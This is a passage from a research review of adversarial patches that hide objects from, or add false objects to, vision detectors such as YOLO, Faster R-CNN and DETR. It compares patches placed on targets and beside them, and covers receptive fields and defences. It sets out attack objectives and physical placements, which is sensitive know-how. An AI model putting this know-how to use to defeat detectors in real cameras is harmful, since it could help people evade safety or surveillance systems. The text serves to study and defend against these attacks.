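Pavlitskaya and colleagues also varied the patch's position from photograph to photograph within each batch, the group that the program uses for one update. Success rose from 72.1% to 73.5%, and they recommend the practice. But their runs that differed only in random seed varied by up to 3.75 points, more than this gain, so the evidence that the practice helps is weak.

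Their first prints failed to hide anything because the training had varied only the position. They then added random changes of colour, brightness, contrast, rotation and size. They report an average success of 56.1% for the random-position method and 35.8% for the growing window. They present these as real-world results, but they describe only training runs on COCO photographs and do not say how many scenes or frames they filmed. The figures may therefore measure success on digital images with simulated changes.

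### Patterning the whole background

Pavlitskaya and colleagues' 100-pixel patch covers 6% of an image. *Attack Anything* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2024) replaces everything except the objects with a pattern. If the objects take up 10% of a photograph, the pattern covers the other 90%, about 16 times the area of the patch. *CBA* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier attack on aerial images, patterns only a patch surrounding an aircraft.

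The training lowers the average objectness score and shrinks the remaining boxes. On COCO photographs, the mAP of YOLOv5x, the largest YOLOv5 model in the test, fell from 68.9% to 26.1%. Lian and colleagues also tested a background of random noise, which reduced mAP to 59.3%. A noisy background alone would therefore account for 9.6 of the 42.8 points lost, and the adversarial pattern for the other 33.2.

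The same control weakens their claim that the patterns transfer well between models in digital tests. YOLOv5x scored between 47.9% and 56.5% against patterns trained on the 18 other detectors, only 3 to 11 points below its score against noise.

The detectors still found many objects when the attacker controlled the entire background. Most of these were among other objects, such as a phone in front of a person, passengers in a bus or things scattered over a table. Lian and colleagues did not alter any of the objects, so an object among others had unaltered pixels around it and was farther from the pattern.

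This may also explain why their physical results look stronger than the digital ones. They displayed the pattern on an LED screen and filmed a bottle of cola in front of it. No other objects were near the bottle, and the pattern surrounded it. Faster R-CNN detected the bottle in every frame with the clean background, in 43.3% of frames with random noise on the screen and in 13.8% with the pattern trained against the detector. For YOLOv3 the three figures were 100%, 46.7% and 4.5%. Noise alone more than halved both detection rates, so a comparison with the clean background exaggerates the effect of the pattern's design.

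The smoothness penalty was essential on the screen. At a threshold of 0.25, the detector found the bottle in 57.3% of frames without the penalty and in none with it. Eykholt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about printed stickers in 2018.

These tests show how much detectors rely on context, but an attacker would need to control the wall, road or screen behind the object, so they provide little evidence of what a small external patch could do.

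### Searching for a position and size with few queries

Every attack described so far in this section used a detector's gradients to design its pattern. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker sees only the detector's boxes and scores and can submit only a limited number of images. Their method, PatchBandit, makes a separate patch for each photograph and chooses the patch's position, pattern and size together.

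The program starts with a small random patch and a grid of possible positions. For each position it records a few features, including the distance to the nearest object, any overlap with that object and the amount of texture. It keeps a running estimate of how much each feature helps the attack. In every round it draws one plausible set of values from that estimate, tries the position that scores best with those values and updates the estimate with the result. The values drawn for a feature vary more when its effect is still uncertain, which leads the program to explore different positions.

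To improve the pattern without gradients, the program tests several randomly altered copies of the patch and adjusts the pattern towards the alterations that lowered the detector's score most. If progress stalls for several rounds, it enlarges the patch and continues.

The tests covered YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and YOLOS. YOLOS, a detector from 2021, is built on a transformer, a type of network that can use information from the whole image when processing each part. An attack counted as successful if it lowered the confidence of the photograph's top-scoring class by at least 0.25 and brought it below 0.10.

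| Detector | Success | Median patch area | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.32% | 1,079 |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.92% | 177 |
| YOLOS | 59.1% | 8.32% | 290 |

MohajerAnsari and colleagues also give the median for YOLOv5 as 49 queries and for Faster R-CNN as 8. Both are about 1/22 of the figures in the table, and the same ratio recurs in their results for fixed-size patches, so the smaller numbers probably count rounds of about 22 queries each. They claim their attack needs more than 1,000 times fewer queries than an earlier black-box patch, which needed about 110,000. Using the table's figure of 1,079, it needs about 100 times fewer. The confidence drop of 0.075 they list for Faster R-CNN is harder to explain, because nearly 90% of the attacks supposedly met a criterion that requires a drop of at least 0.25.

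Adapting the patch's size clearly helped, since a fixed patch covering 14.8% of the image succeeded less often on all three detectors. The evidence that the position features helped is mixed. Without them, the method did slightly better on YOLOv5 and YOLOS. On Faster R-CNN it did almost equally well but needed about twice as many queries.

PatchBandit's aim is narrower than Lee and Kolter's, because suppressing the top-scoring class can leave every other class detectable. Its patches may also overlap the objects. MohajerAnsari and colleagues say that the position features steer the search towards regions that contain objects, and they do not report separate results for patches that stayed outside. In their small physical trial, they put the printed patch on a bottle. YOLOv5 classified the bottle as a chair or a television in two of the four conditions, and in the other two it still detected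 a bottle but misplaced the box. The success rates therefore apply to an attacker who may cover the target. Finding an external patch would require a search that excludes positions overlapping the objects.

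## Why do pixels outside an object matter, and how far does the effect reach?

An external patch can hide a target only if the detector uses pixels outside the target to identify it. Detectors built from convolutional layers always do this to some extent. Each output of such a layer depends on a small square of neighbouring values, often 3 by 3, and the next layer combines those outputs in the same way. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) explains that after three 3 by 3 layers, one output depends on 7 by 7 pixels. That square is the output's theoretical receptive field, and no pixel outside it can affect the output.

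Adding layers steadily widens the square of pixels that can influence a prediction, called the theoretical receptive field, and layers that shrink the image widen it faster. In a deep detector, this field can cover the whole image. A patch could then affect the detection of any object in view, but the field's size doesn't show how strongly.

### The effective receptive field

In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured a pixel's influence by how much an output changes when that pixel changes slightly, which is the derivative of the output with respect to the pixel. Pixels near the centre of the receptive field have far more influence than those near the edge, because they have many more paths through the layers to the output. Along one row of the 7 by 7 square, the seven pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths.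 With more layers, the counts approach a bell-shaped Gaussian curve. The effective receptive field is the area in which a pixel's influence is not negligible.

For n layers of equally weighted k-by-k squares, the standard deviation of the curve is

σ = √( n(k² − 1) / 12 )

A network with 30 layers of 3 by 3 filters has a theoretical receptive field 61 pixels wide, but its effective field has a standard deviation (σ) of only 4.5 pixels. With 120 layers, the theoretical field is 241 pixels wide and σ is 8.9 pixels, so making the network four times as deep only doubles the width of the effective field.

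The formula describes an idealised network, but Luo and colleagues found the same tendency in a network they trained to label street scenes. Its theoretical field was 505 by 505 pixels. Its effective field was about 100 pixels in diameter before training and nearly 150 afterwards, so it still covered only 7% of the theoretical field's area. The effective field may have grown because the network learned to use more of each object's surroundings.

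To see what this means for a patch, suppose a detector's σ is 60 pixels. The influence of a pixel at distance d, relative to the peak, is

exp( −d² / 2σ² )

The connection's strength falls to 0.61 of its central value at 60 pixels, 0.14 at 120 and 0.01 at 180. A border around a small sign therefore loses little of its influence, but a patch 180 pixels away has a connection about 90 times weaker than at the centre.

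Luo and colleagues' measure concerns slight changes, but an attacker makes large, optimised ones. The effective field indicates where a patch will be weaker, but it doesn't set a distance beyond which the patch must fail.

### Why detectors learn to use context

Surroundings usually help a detector identify an object. A blurred shape on water is more likely to be a boat than a car, and a network learns to use such patterns during training. The design of faster detectors also lets surroundings affect the result. R-CNN, a predecessor of Faster R-CNN, ran its network separately on each region proposal, so nothing outside the proposal could affect the result for that region. YOLO and Faster R-CNN process the whole image once and reuse the features for every box. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, point out that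 this makes them faster and more accurate but also brings in context that a designer cannot easily remove.

Context can also protect a detector. *Auto-Context R-CNN* (2018) adds features from the eight areas surrounding each candidate box. This improved the detector's accuracy and made it more robust when a patch half as wide and half as high as the box covered part of the object. Removing context to stop external patches may therefore make patches placed on the object more effective.

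### A patch in the corner of the picture

Saha and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit this reliance on context. They placed a patch 100 pixels wide in the top left corner of photographs 416 pixels wide and trained the patch to make YOLOv2 miss one class of object. For each class, they used only photographs in which no object of that class overlapped the patch.

To keep false boxes from distorting mAP, they trained the patch to lower the correct class's probability at the real objects' positions and discarded false boxes on the patch before calculating the score.

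An adversarial patch designed separately for each photograph and placed in a corner reduced YOLOv2's mAP on Pascal VOC from 76.0% to 55.4%. A white patch in the same corner left mAP at 76.3% and random noise left it at 76.2%, so the loss came from the pattern's design. A universal patch for each class did about as well on new photographs, reducing mAP from 76.9% to 56.2%.

The effect varied greatly between classes. The universal patches cut average precision for aeroplanes from 79.3% to 29.7%, but cut it for dining tables only from 77.4% to 77.1%. Aeroplanes often appear against plain sky, which may make their surroundings more informative. They may also have been larger or nearer the corner, but Saha and colleagues do not break the results down by distance.

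The same attack on KITTI, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car, cut average precision from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars and from 51.7% to 34.2% for people. Cars and pedestrians are usually on the ground, well below the patch in the top left corner, so its effect probably reached across a considerable part of the image.

### Training a detector to rely less on context

If the patch works through context, a detector that uses less context should resist it. Saha and colleagues' main defence, Grad-Defense, adds a penalty during training. For each detection, the program calculates how strongly every position in an intermediate layer influences the class score. Writing β for the size of that influence, the extra loss is

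L_context = − (sum of β inside the box) / (sum of β over the whole image)

If 70% of the influence comes from inside the box, the loss is −0.7. Training pushes the loss towards −1, where all the influence in that layer comes from inside the box.

Saha and colleagues also tried two blunter methods. In one, they pasted objects into unrelated photographs and trained on the results, so that the surroundings became a less reliable guide. In the other, they replaced the filters in the later layers with 1 by 1 filters, which cannot combine neighbouring positions. They trained new universal patches against each detector. The table gives mAP in percent.

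| Detector | No patch | With patch | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 76.9 | 56.2 | 20.6 |
| Grad-Defense | 76.1 | 64.8 | 11.3 |
| Trained on pasted objects | 65.7 | 60.4 | 5.3 |
| 1 by 1 filters in later layers | 59.6 | 59.6 | 0.0 |

The last row is the clearest evidence that the patch works through the receptive field. When the later layers could not carry information across the image, the patch had no effect. But this variant is a poor defence because it scored lower without a patch than Grad-Defense did under attack. Not all of its 17-point loss of accuracy comes from losing context, since smaller filters also reduce the network's capacity.

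Grad-Defense cut the damage by almost half in exchange for a loss of less than one point of mAP. It penalizes the use of information from outside the object but doesn't prevent it, which is probably why the patch still had some effect.

### A layer that connects every position

The 1 by 1 filters shortened the detector's reach. Huang and colleagues studied the opposite change in 2020 by adding a non-local block to Faster R-CNN. At each position k, the block computes

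y_k = (1/C) · Σ_m exp( θ(x_k)ᵀ φ(x_m) ) · g(x_m)

z_k = W_z · y_k + x_k

Here x_k holds the features at position k, and the sum runs over every position m in the image. The network learns the transformations θ, φ and g and the matrix W_z. The exponential is the weight of position m in the result for position k, and C rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The second line adds the result to the original features.

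Distance does not appear in the formula. Suppose the exponent is 2 for a stop sign's own position and 0 for each of two distant positions. The sign's position has a weight of 0.79 and the others have 0.11 each. If a patch at one of the distant positions raises that position's exponent to 4, that position's weight becomes 0.87 and the sign's own weight drops to 0.12. The sign's original features remain because x_k is added, but the patch now adds a large contribution to them.

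Huang and colleagues trained two versions of Faster R-CNN on COCO, one with the block and one without, both using ResNet-101, a deep convolutional network, as the backbone. They then designed patches for each version separately, using 721 frames from five in-car videos. The version without the block is a fair control because it faced patches designed against it.

For the hiding attack, the program lowers the stop-sign probability of every region proposal j:

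choose P to minimise Σ_j p_j(stop sign)

For the appearing attack, they chose a boat as the false object. A pattern that merely resembles a boat would not demonstrate any long-range effect, so the objective has two parts:

choose P to minimise − ε · Σ_away log p_j(boat) − (1 − ε) · Σ_on log p_j

The first sum covers proposals that do not overlap the patch and favors classifying them as boats. The second covers proposals that overlap the patch and favors keeping them as background. Huang and colleagues set ε to 0.4. The attack was weak when ε was too small, and the detector reported boats on or around the patch when ε was too large.

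### Hidden signs and false boats

The test used 4,073 frames from 36 other in-car videos. None of the training or test videos contained a boat. The hiding patch was 1.5 times the width and height of the stop sign and stood below it, at a distance of 1.5 times the sign's height. The appearing patch was twice the sign's width and height. A hiding attack counted as successful if the detector missed at least one stop sign that it had found in the unaltered frame.

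| Result | Plain Faster R-CNN | With non-local block |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate without a patch | 78.6% | 80.6% |
| Stop sign hidden | 7.6% | 52.7% |
| False boat clear of the patch | 0% | 53.5% |
| False boat with under 40% of its box on the patch | 6.6% | 55.4% |

The block slightly improved ordinary detection but made hiding about seven times as frequent. The boat detections are even stronger evidence of long-range influence. In the plain detector, the patch could only produce them on or partly overlapping the patch, but with the block it produced them elsewhere in more than half the frames, and some covered large areas.

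Huang and colleagues did not test a plain board of the same size, so the detector may have missed some signs simply because a new object was in view. The low miss rate on the plain detector suggests that this was rare. A plain board is also unlikely to make a detector report boats in half of the frames.

### Mapping the effective positions

Huang and colleagues moved the patch around the sign on an 11 by 11 grid to find out where it works. Each cell was 1.5 times as wide and as high as the stop sign, so the outermost positions were 7.5 sign widths or heights from the centre. They tested the detector with the block on 670 frames in which it had found a stop sign, and the plain detector on 645 such frames.

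With the block, the success rate was above 10% everywhere on the map and above 30% at most positions. It was highest near the sign, roughly constant farther out, and lower along the top, bottom and right edges. Without the block, it exceeded 10% only in a small, roughly circular area around the sign. That shape fits the Gaussian effective field that Luo and colleagues describe.

The patch was trained only below the sign, but it also worked when placed on other sides of it. It was less fragile than Pavlitskaya and colleagues' fixed-position patch, probably because Huang's group trained on signs of many sizes in many parts of the frame.

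The map measures distance in sign widths, but a receptive field has a size in pixels. Five cells span about 158 pixels for a sign 21 pixels wide and 750 pixels for one 100 pixels wide. The outer positions also fit inside the frame only when the sign is fairly small. So although the map shows convincingly that the block extends the patch's reach, it does not give a range in pixels for either detector.

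### What the gradient argument proves

Huang and colleagues also explain the wider reach mathematically. They simplify the block to one feature per position and replace the exponential with a plain product, which gives

y_i = (W_g / N) · x_i · Σ_j x_j²

where N is the number of positions and W_g is a learned constant. The derivative of y_i shows how strongly each position influences it:

for position i itself: (W_g / N) · ( Σ_{j≠i} x_j² + 3x_i² )

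for any other position m: (W_g / N) · 2 · x_i · x_m

The second expression has no distance term, so far and near positions can have equal influence. The ordinary convolutional layers before the block add a Gaussian peak of influence around the target. Together, these two effects should produce a peak near the sign and a level area beyond it, much like the map. Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker effect at the image's edges to a patch there affecting fewer of the block's inputs.

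They conclude that the influence is non-zero everywhere as long as some feature is non-zero, but their formula requires both x_i and x_m to be non-zero. The formula also shows that a single distant position normally has very little influence. With 2,500 positions and every feature equal to 1, the derivative is 2,502 units for the position itself and 2 for any other.

A patch can overcome this by producing large features. If it covers 100 of the 2,500 positions and raises their features from 1 to 10, the sum of squares rises from 2,500 to 12,400, and the patch supplies 81% of it. The derivation shows that a distant patch can affect the detection of the sign, but only the experiments can show whether the patch's features are strong enough to hide the sign.

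### Printed patches outdoors

Huang and colleagues printed a stop sign 19.3 cm wide and patches 28.5 cm wide, and filmed them outdoors with a smartphone. For the hiding attack, they filmed at six locations, once with the patch and once without, using about 110 frames from each video. They placed the patch below or in front of the sign at no fixed distance.

In their text, they report that the detection rate fell from 87.2% to 48.0%, but their table gives 89.9% and 47.6%. They don't explain the difference, though one pair may be an average over the videos and the other over all frames. Either way, the detector lost around 40 percentage points and still found nearly half of the signs.

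In the appearing attack, which used four locations, the detector reported a boat in 0.8% of frames without the patch and 31.3% with it. All of these physical trials used the detector with the block. Huang and colleagues left out the detector without it because the digital attacks had barely affected that version, so the physical trials lack the control that makes the digital results persuasive.

### Why did a distant patch work on YOLOv3?

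YOLOv3 has no non-local block, yet Lee and Kolter hid objects from it with a patch placed some distance away from them. On Huang's plain Faster R-CNN, a patch near the sign hid the sign in only 7.6% of frames. Both groups found that the effect weakens with distance, but they differ on how much of it remains.

Lee and Kolter's webcam trial and Pavlitskaya and colleagues' size tests both showed that patch size matters on YOLOv3. A larger patch has more effect partly because its edge is closer to the object. With a σ of 60 pixels, a patch 100 pixels wide and centred 180 pixels away has its near edge at 130 pixels, where the influence is 0.10, compared with 0.01 at the patch's centre. But size may not explain the gap between Lee and Kolter's results and those of Huang and colleagues. Lee and Kolter's patches were 80 to 120 pixels wide, while Huang and colleagues' patch was 60 pixels wide for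 a 40-pixel sign and 150 for a 100-pixel sign. Huang and colleagues report only the range of sign sizes, from about 21 to 660 pixels, and did not try a larger patch on the plain detector.

Some of the difference probably comes from how success was measured. Lee and Kolter's mAP includes false boxes and photographs in which the patch covered part of an object. Saha and colleagues excluded both and found a loss of 20.6 points on YOLOv2, about half the 41.6 points Lee and Kolter found on YOLOv3. The two groups also used different detectors and objectives, so the comparison is rough. Pavlitskaya and colleagues' comparison with a white patch shows that the suppression on YOLOv3 is real, even if mAP overstates it.

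The confidence threshold is a weak explanation, because Lee and Kolter's patch removed most of the clean mAP at every threshold they tried. Huang and colleagues do not state their threshold.

Based on network depth alone, we would expect the opposite, because ResNet-101 has more layers than YOLOv3's backbone. In Luo and colleagues' analysis, adding layers or shrinking the image widens the effective field, while skip connections, which carry features past a layer unchanged, narrow it. None of these groups measured the fields of both detectors.

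Faster R-CNN's two-stage design is a more promising explanation. Its second stage works on features taken from inside each proposal, so it cannot bring in new information from elsewhere in the image. YOLO's later layers can, and Saha and colleagues' test with 1 by 1 filters showed that the corner patch depended on those layers. This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has tested it directly. Repeating Huang's map on YOLOv3, with the same patch and definition of success, would show whether the detectors really differ.

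### Transformer detectors

Transformer detectors rely on attention, the operation behind the non-local block. DETR (2020) extracts features with a convolutional network and passes them to a transformer, where each position has a query and a key. The weight one position gives to another depends on the product of its own query and the other's key.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, designed a patch to exploit this. Their extra objective is

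choose P to maximise (1/n) · Σ_j q_j · k_P / √d

where q_j is the query at position j, k_P is the key at the patch's position, n is the number of positions and d is the length of each key. If one key matches nearly every query, most positions draw their information from the patch. An ordinary gradient attack largely overlooks this route, because in most layers the gradient through the attention weights is about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the features themselves.

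The test used 100 COCO photographs, enlarged so that the shorter side was 800 pixels, with a 64×64-pixel patch near the top left corner. The patch covered less than 0.64% of the image. The scores exclude any box that lay mostly on the patch. The table gives mAP in percent for four versions of DETR.

| Backbone | No patch | Ordinary objective | With attention objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 |
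| ResNet-50, finer features | 54.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-101, finer features | 56.7 | 34.7 | 4.2 |

Lovisotto and colleagues then replaced the features at the patch's single target position with those from the clean photograph. This raised mAP from 21.0% to 51.9% for the ResNet-50 version and from 2.1% to 48.9% for ResNet-101, whose original mAP was 54.4%. One position out of at least 625 therefore caused nearly all of the drop in mAP.

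These losses are much larger than those in Saha and colleagues' comparable test. Both groups made a separate patch for each photograph, placed it in a corner and ignored predicted boxes on the patch. YOLOv2 lost 27% of its mAP to a patch covering almost 6% of the image, while DETR lost between 60% and 96% to a patch covering about a tenth as much of the image. This suggests that distant patches work better on DETR than on YOLOv2, though the groups used different photographs and objectives, and Saha's group attacked one class at a time.

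The only direct comparison of positions comes from image classifiers. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, kept an accuracy of 49.0% with the patch in the corner and 31.1% with it in the centre. ViT-B, a transformer, fell to 0.1% and 0.2%. Position made little difference to ViT-B, as expected if attention does not depend on distance, but its accuracy was so close to zero that there was little room for a difference to show. DeiT-B, another transformer, stayed further above zero, and position still made little difference, with accuracies of 13.1% and 11.7%.

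Lovisotto's group did not print the DETR patches or move them to other positions. Many newer detectors use deformable attention, in which each position reads from only a few selected points. Alam and Alouani (2023), in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, report that attacks on ordinary transformers fail against this design. They instead use two patches, one to redirect the selected points and one to supply the misleading pattern. Together the patches covered less than 1% of the image and reduced average precision on COCO to zero. According to *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), the first patch redirects the points of positions near it. If so, an attacker may again have to place something close to the target.

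Jayasundara and colleagues' own attack reduced the mAP of DINO, a detector with deformable attention, from 56.8% to 1.4%. But it makes faint changes to every pixel, including the objects', so it shows that the attention is vulnerable but not that a distant patch can exploit it. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) has the same limitation, since it uses whole-image attacks to conclude that DETR's attention gives insufficient protection. MohajerAnsari and colleagues used patches in 2026 and had less success against the transformer YOLOS than against two convolutional detectors, but their patches could overlap the objects.

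Some evidence also suggests that broad attention can help a network resist attack. *PatchGuard* (2025) found that transformers that look for anomalies in images were less vulnerable on brain scans where each position drew on many others. When attention is spread widely, any one position normally contributes little. Lovisotto's attack succeeded by concentrating attention on a single position, so broad attention may protect a network only while the attacker cannot redirect it. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how a patch's effect on a transformer detector changes as the patch moves farther from the target.

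## How do patches beside the target compare with patches on it?

Few researchers have compared patches on and beside the same targets, using the same detector and scene. Most of those who did worked with cars and aircraft seen from above. An overhead camera captures both a car's roof and the ground around it, so an attacker can put a pattern on either.

### A sheet on the roof or strips on the ground

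In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared patches on car roofs with patches on the ground around the cars, using a YOLOv3 detector they had retrained on overhead photographs. The roof patch was a single sheet of 1.19 by 0.84 metres. The ground patch consisted of three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, along both sides and one end of the car. The strips' total area was 1.9 square metres, nearly twice that of the sheet.

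They filmed a side street from 40 metres up in a tall building and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. For each place they designed patterns with white-box access, using photographs taken there. The program lowered the highest objectness score in each photograph, with penalties for unprintable colours and rough patterns. It scaled each pattern to roughly the size the print would have in the scene and randomly varied its rotation, brightness, contrast and noise.

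The comparison uses results from the street only, because the cars in the car park stood so close together that ground strips around one car would have covered parts of the cars next to it.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) repeated the digital tests on the street scene, again with YOLOv3. They added a layout with only two strips, one on each side of the car.

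### Digital results

Both groups measured the average reduction in a car's objectness score. A drop from 0.90 to 0.27, for example, is a 70% reduction. Woo and Lee also calculated mAP, which was 56.2% without a patch. For comparison, both groups tested random patterns in the same positions.

| Pattern | Score reduction, Du and colleagues | Score reduction, Woo and Lee | mAP, Woo and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
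| Roof, random | 29.0% | 29.1% | 20.0% |
| Roof, designed | 71.2% | 72.6% | 6.0% |
| Three strips, random | 22.0% | 20.7% | 27.3% |
| Three strips, designed | 81.4% | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Two strips, random | not tested | 15.7% | 39.7% |
| Two strips, designed | not tested | 67.4% | 10.9% |

In both studies' digital tests, the three ground strips reduced the detector's scores more than the roof sheet did, but the roof sheet did slightly better on mAP. The program was designed to lower the scores, whereas mAP is closer to measuring whether the detector still finds the cars.

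The same disagreement affects a finding about weather. Both groups also trained patterns on images with simulated rain, snow, fog and changes in light, and both concluded that this did not help. In Woo and Lee's tests, the weather-trained patterns reduced scores less, but they were the stronger attack in all three layouts when measured by mAP. They left an mAP of 4.1% instead of 6.0% for the roof sheet, and 4.9% instead of 7.5% for the three strips.

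### Results after printing

Du and colleagues printed the patterns on coated paper and filmed their own cars with and without them. With the cars parked in sunlight, the roof sheet cut the grey car's objectness score to 25.1% of its usual value, and the ground strips cut it to 42.9%. For the white car, the figures were 28.5% and 74.8%. The roof sheet was clearly stronger on both cars, so the digital ranking by score reduction did not hold for the printed patterns.

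Suppose the detector normally gives each car a score of 0.90 and uses a threshold of 0.5. The roof sheet would lower the average score to 0.23 for the grey car and 0.26 for the white one, and the detector would usually miss both. The strips would lower the averages to 0.39 and 0.67, so the detector would usually still report the white car. Du and colleagues give actual detection rates only for the roof patches.

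The ground strips may have done little more to the white car than randomly patterned paper would have. They lowered its score by about 25%, and random strips had lowered scores by 22% in the digital tests. The researchers did not print a random pattern, so the physical results do not show how much of the drop came from the design and how much from putting any paper around the car.

The location also mattered about as much as the position of the patch. In the car park, the roof sheet left the white car with 74.6% of its score, almost the same as the ground strips did in the street. The grey car kept 50.9%, twice as much as with the roof sheet in the street. In digital tests, the car-park sheet had been stronger than the street sheet, reducing the score by 87.8% against 71.2%. The height and the pattern both differed between the two locations, so either could explain the change.

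Woo and Lee also present a table of physical results, but its figures and frame counts are the same as those of Du and colleagues, whom the caption cites. Their paper therefore adds a second set of digital results but doesn't independently confirm that the ranking reverses when the patches are printed. The only evidence for that reversal comes from tests of one detector on two parked cars in one street, in sunlight.

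### Results on other detectors

Woo and Lee acknowledge that results on YOLOv3 alone may not apply to other detectors. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) covers ten detectors, with aircraft as the targets. Each patch was either at the centre of the aircraft or outside it, directly above it in the image. The patch's size and distance depended on the size of the aircraft. The measure was average precision, with the detector's output on clean images counted as 100%.

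On YOLOv2, the on-target patch left 6.3% and the external patch left 20.7%. On SSD, another early one-stage detector, the external patch left 44.6%, while the on-target patch left 21.1% according to the paper's text or 25.1% according to its table. But on Faster R-CNN, the external patch did slightly better, leaving 30.3% against 32.9% for the on-target patch. So even in digital tests, one placement is unlikely to be better for every detector.

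The result for Faster R-CNN is surprising because Huang and colleagues had hidden stop signs from their plain version of that detector in only 7.6% of frames. Their patch was 1.5 sign heights from the sign, and the aircraft patch may have been closer. Average precision also falls when a patch causes false detections, which Huang's measure does not count.

Placing a patch on the target did not guarantee success either. A detector based on the Swin Transformer, a network that uses attention, retained 73.6% of its average precision against an on-target patch, even though the attacker had used that detector to design the patch.

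### The drone trial in which every patch failed

In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested both placements in harder conditions. A drone filmed a Jeep driving around a desert property in California, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). The researchers fixed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. The main prints were 4 feet (1.2 metres) square. The researchers used Lee and Kolter's method to design the patches against four versions of Faster R-CNN, one trained on COCO alone and three retrained on different collections of overhead images.

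The footage consisted of 22 video sequences, with and without patches. The researchers found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. The patch on the roof neither hid the Jeep nor caused false detections on its own surface. Because both placements failed, the trial does not show which is better.

The patches had worked on digital images, but often by adding false detections instead of hiding vehicles. One version of the detector was trained to find a military vehicle in drone photographs of a desert. The smaller patch cut its mAP from 71% to 14%, and the larger one cut it to 2%. Average recall fell much less, from 77% to 74% with the smaller patch and 73% with the larger. The detector still placed boxes on nearly all the vehicles it had found before, perhaps with less confidence, but false boxes greatly reduced its precision. With the version trained on overhead photographs of cars,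 the larger patch did hide the targets, also cutting average recall from 62% to 1%. A random patch of the same size cut recall to 38%.

False detections matter more for a patch on the target than for one beside it. If a roof patch hides the Jeep but makes the detector report three other vehicles there, anyone watching the output still knows where to look. Hartnett and colleagues recognised this problem before they flew the drone, but they still put patches on the Jeep because it could move the patches past many different backgrounds.

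The detector reported many false objects on the prints in close-up phone photographs and none on a plain white wall, which suggests that printing alone did not destroy the patterns. But in a phone photograph of the Jeep with several patches attached, it reported no false objects on them, which points to scale or lighting as the cause of the failure.

Hartnett and colleagues consider scale the most likely explanation. In the satellite images used to design one patch, each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents a square 48 metres across. The printed patch was about 40 times smaller. In a digital example, shrinking either the patch or the photograph to 89.5% of its size removed the effect. The researchers trained one patch at random sizes between half and double the original and saw no noticeable improvement, but the print's 40-fold reduction was far outside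 that range.

Du and colleagues avoided this problem by training on pictures of the intended scene and scaling the pattern to match the print. They also filmed from between a third and half the height, so the results of the two trials do not contradict each other. Hartnett and colleagues conclude that such attacks are no immediate threat to safety-critical systems, though they concede that better detectors, other attacks or more careful preparation could change the result. The failure of their trial is good evidence that a patch designed without considering the camera's height will not work, whether it lies on the vehicle or on the ground.

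### Access and space

An on-target patch requires contact with the target. Du and colleagues argue that ground strips are more convenient because the driver can park inside the pattern without modifying the car. None of these experiments measured effort, and avoiding contact matters less here than for a stop sign, since someone hiding their own car can easily reach its roof. The external patch also had a practical problem in the car park, because it needed ground that other cars already occupied.

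### The target's own features

A roof patch covers part of the car, while ground strips leave all of it visible. Woo and Lee's tests with random patterns give a measure of this difference. A random sheet on the roof lowered mAP by 36 points, three random strips by 29 and two random strips by 17. Designed patterns lowered it by a further 14, 20 and 29 points, respectively. Most of the roof sheet's effect on mAP therefore came from its presence on the car, while the effect of two strips came mainly from their design.

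Woo and Lee say the optimised patterns caused most of the drop in performance. Their score-reduction figures support this, but their mAP figures support it only for the two-strip layout.

Covering part of an object does not always hurt detection so much. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, random noise patches on aircraft left all seven YOLO detectors with at least 94% of their average precision. The effect presumably depends on how much of the target a patch covers and which parts.

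### The area needed

In the digital comparison, the ground strips reduced scores more than the roof sheet did, but they had almost twice its area. Two strips, covering about 1.3 square metres, did worse than the roof sheet, which covered 1.0. This suggests that a patch beside the target needs more area than one on it for the same effect. However, neither group compared equal areas, and removing a strip also changes the layout.

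An on-target patch can be small. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) reports that patches much smaller than an aircraft hid the whole aircraft in digital images, while noise patches of similar size had far less effect. Lian and colleagues object that an overhead camera may not capture the pattern of such a small patch, and that enlarging it covers the aircraft. Patches beside the target can be larger without covering it, as in the background attacks that Lian's group developed.

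### Movement of the camera and the target

Woo and Lee attribute the reversal after printing to changes in how the pattern lines up with the car. In a digital test, the program places the strips in exactly the intended position. On a real street, a slightly misplaced strip or a change of viewpoint alters that alignment, while a roof sheet stays in the same place on the car. This explanation is plausible, but neither group tested it by moving the strips or the camera in controlled steps.

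Simple geometry supports it. A roof 1.5 metres above the ground, seen from 45 degrees off the vertical, appears to shift by 1.5 metres against the ground behind it, which is more than seven times the width of a strip. The car's body may also block the view of the strip on the far side. The random changes in Du and colleagues' training included neither effect.

The strips' narrowness may also be a cause. They were less than a quarter as wide as the shorter side of the roof sheet, so a camera 40 metres away would lose their finer detail first. Woo and Lee's tests of the smoothness penalty are consistent with this. Even in digital tests, three strips trained without the penalty reduced scores by only 33.2%, compared with 80.8% for a moderate penalty. Too large a penalty made the pattern nearly uniform in colour, and the reduction fell to 47.2%.

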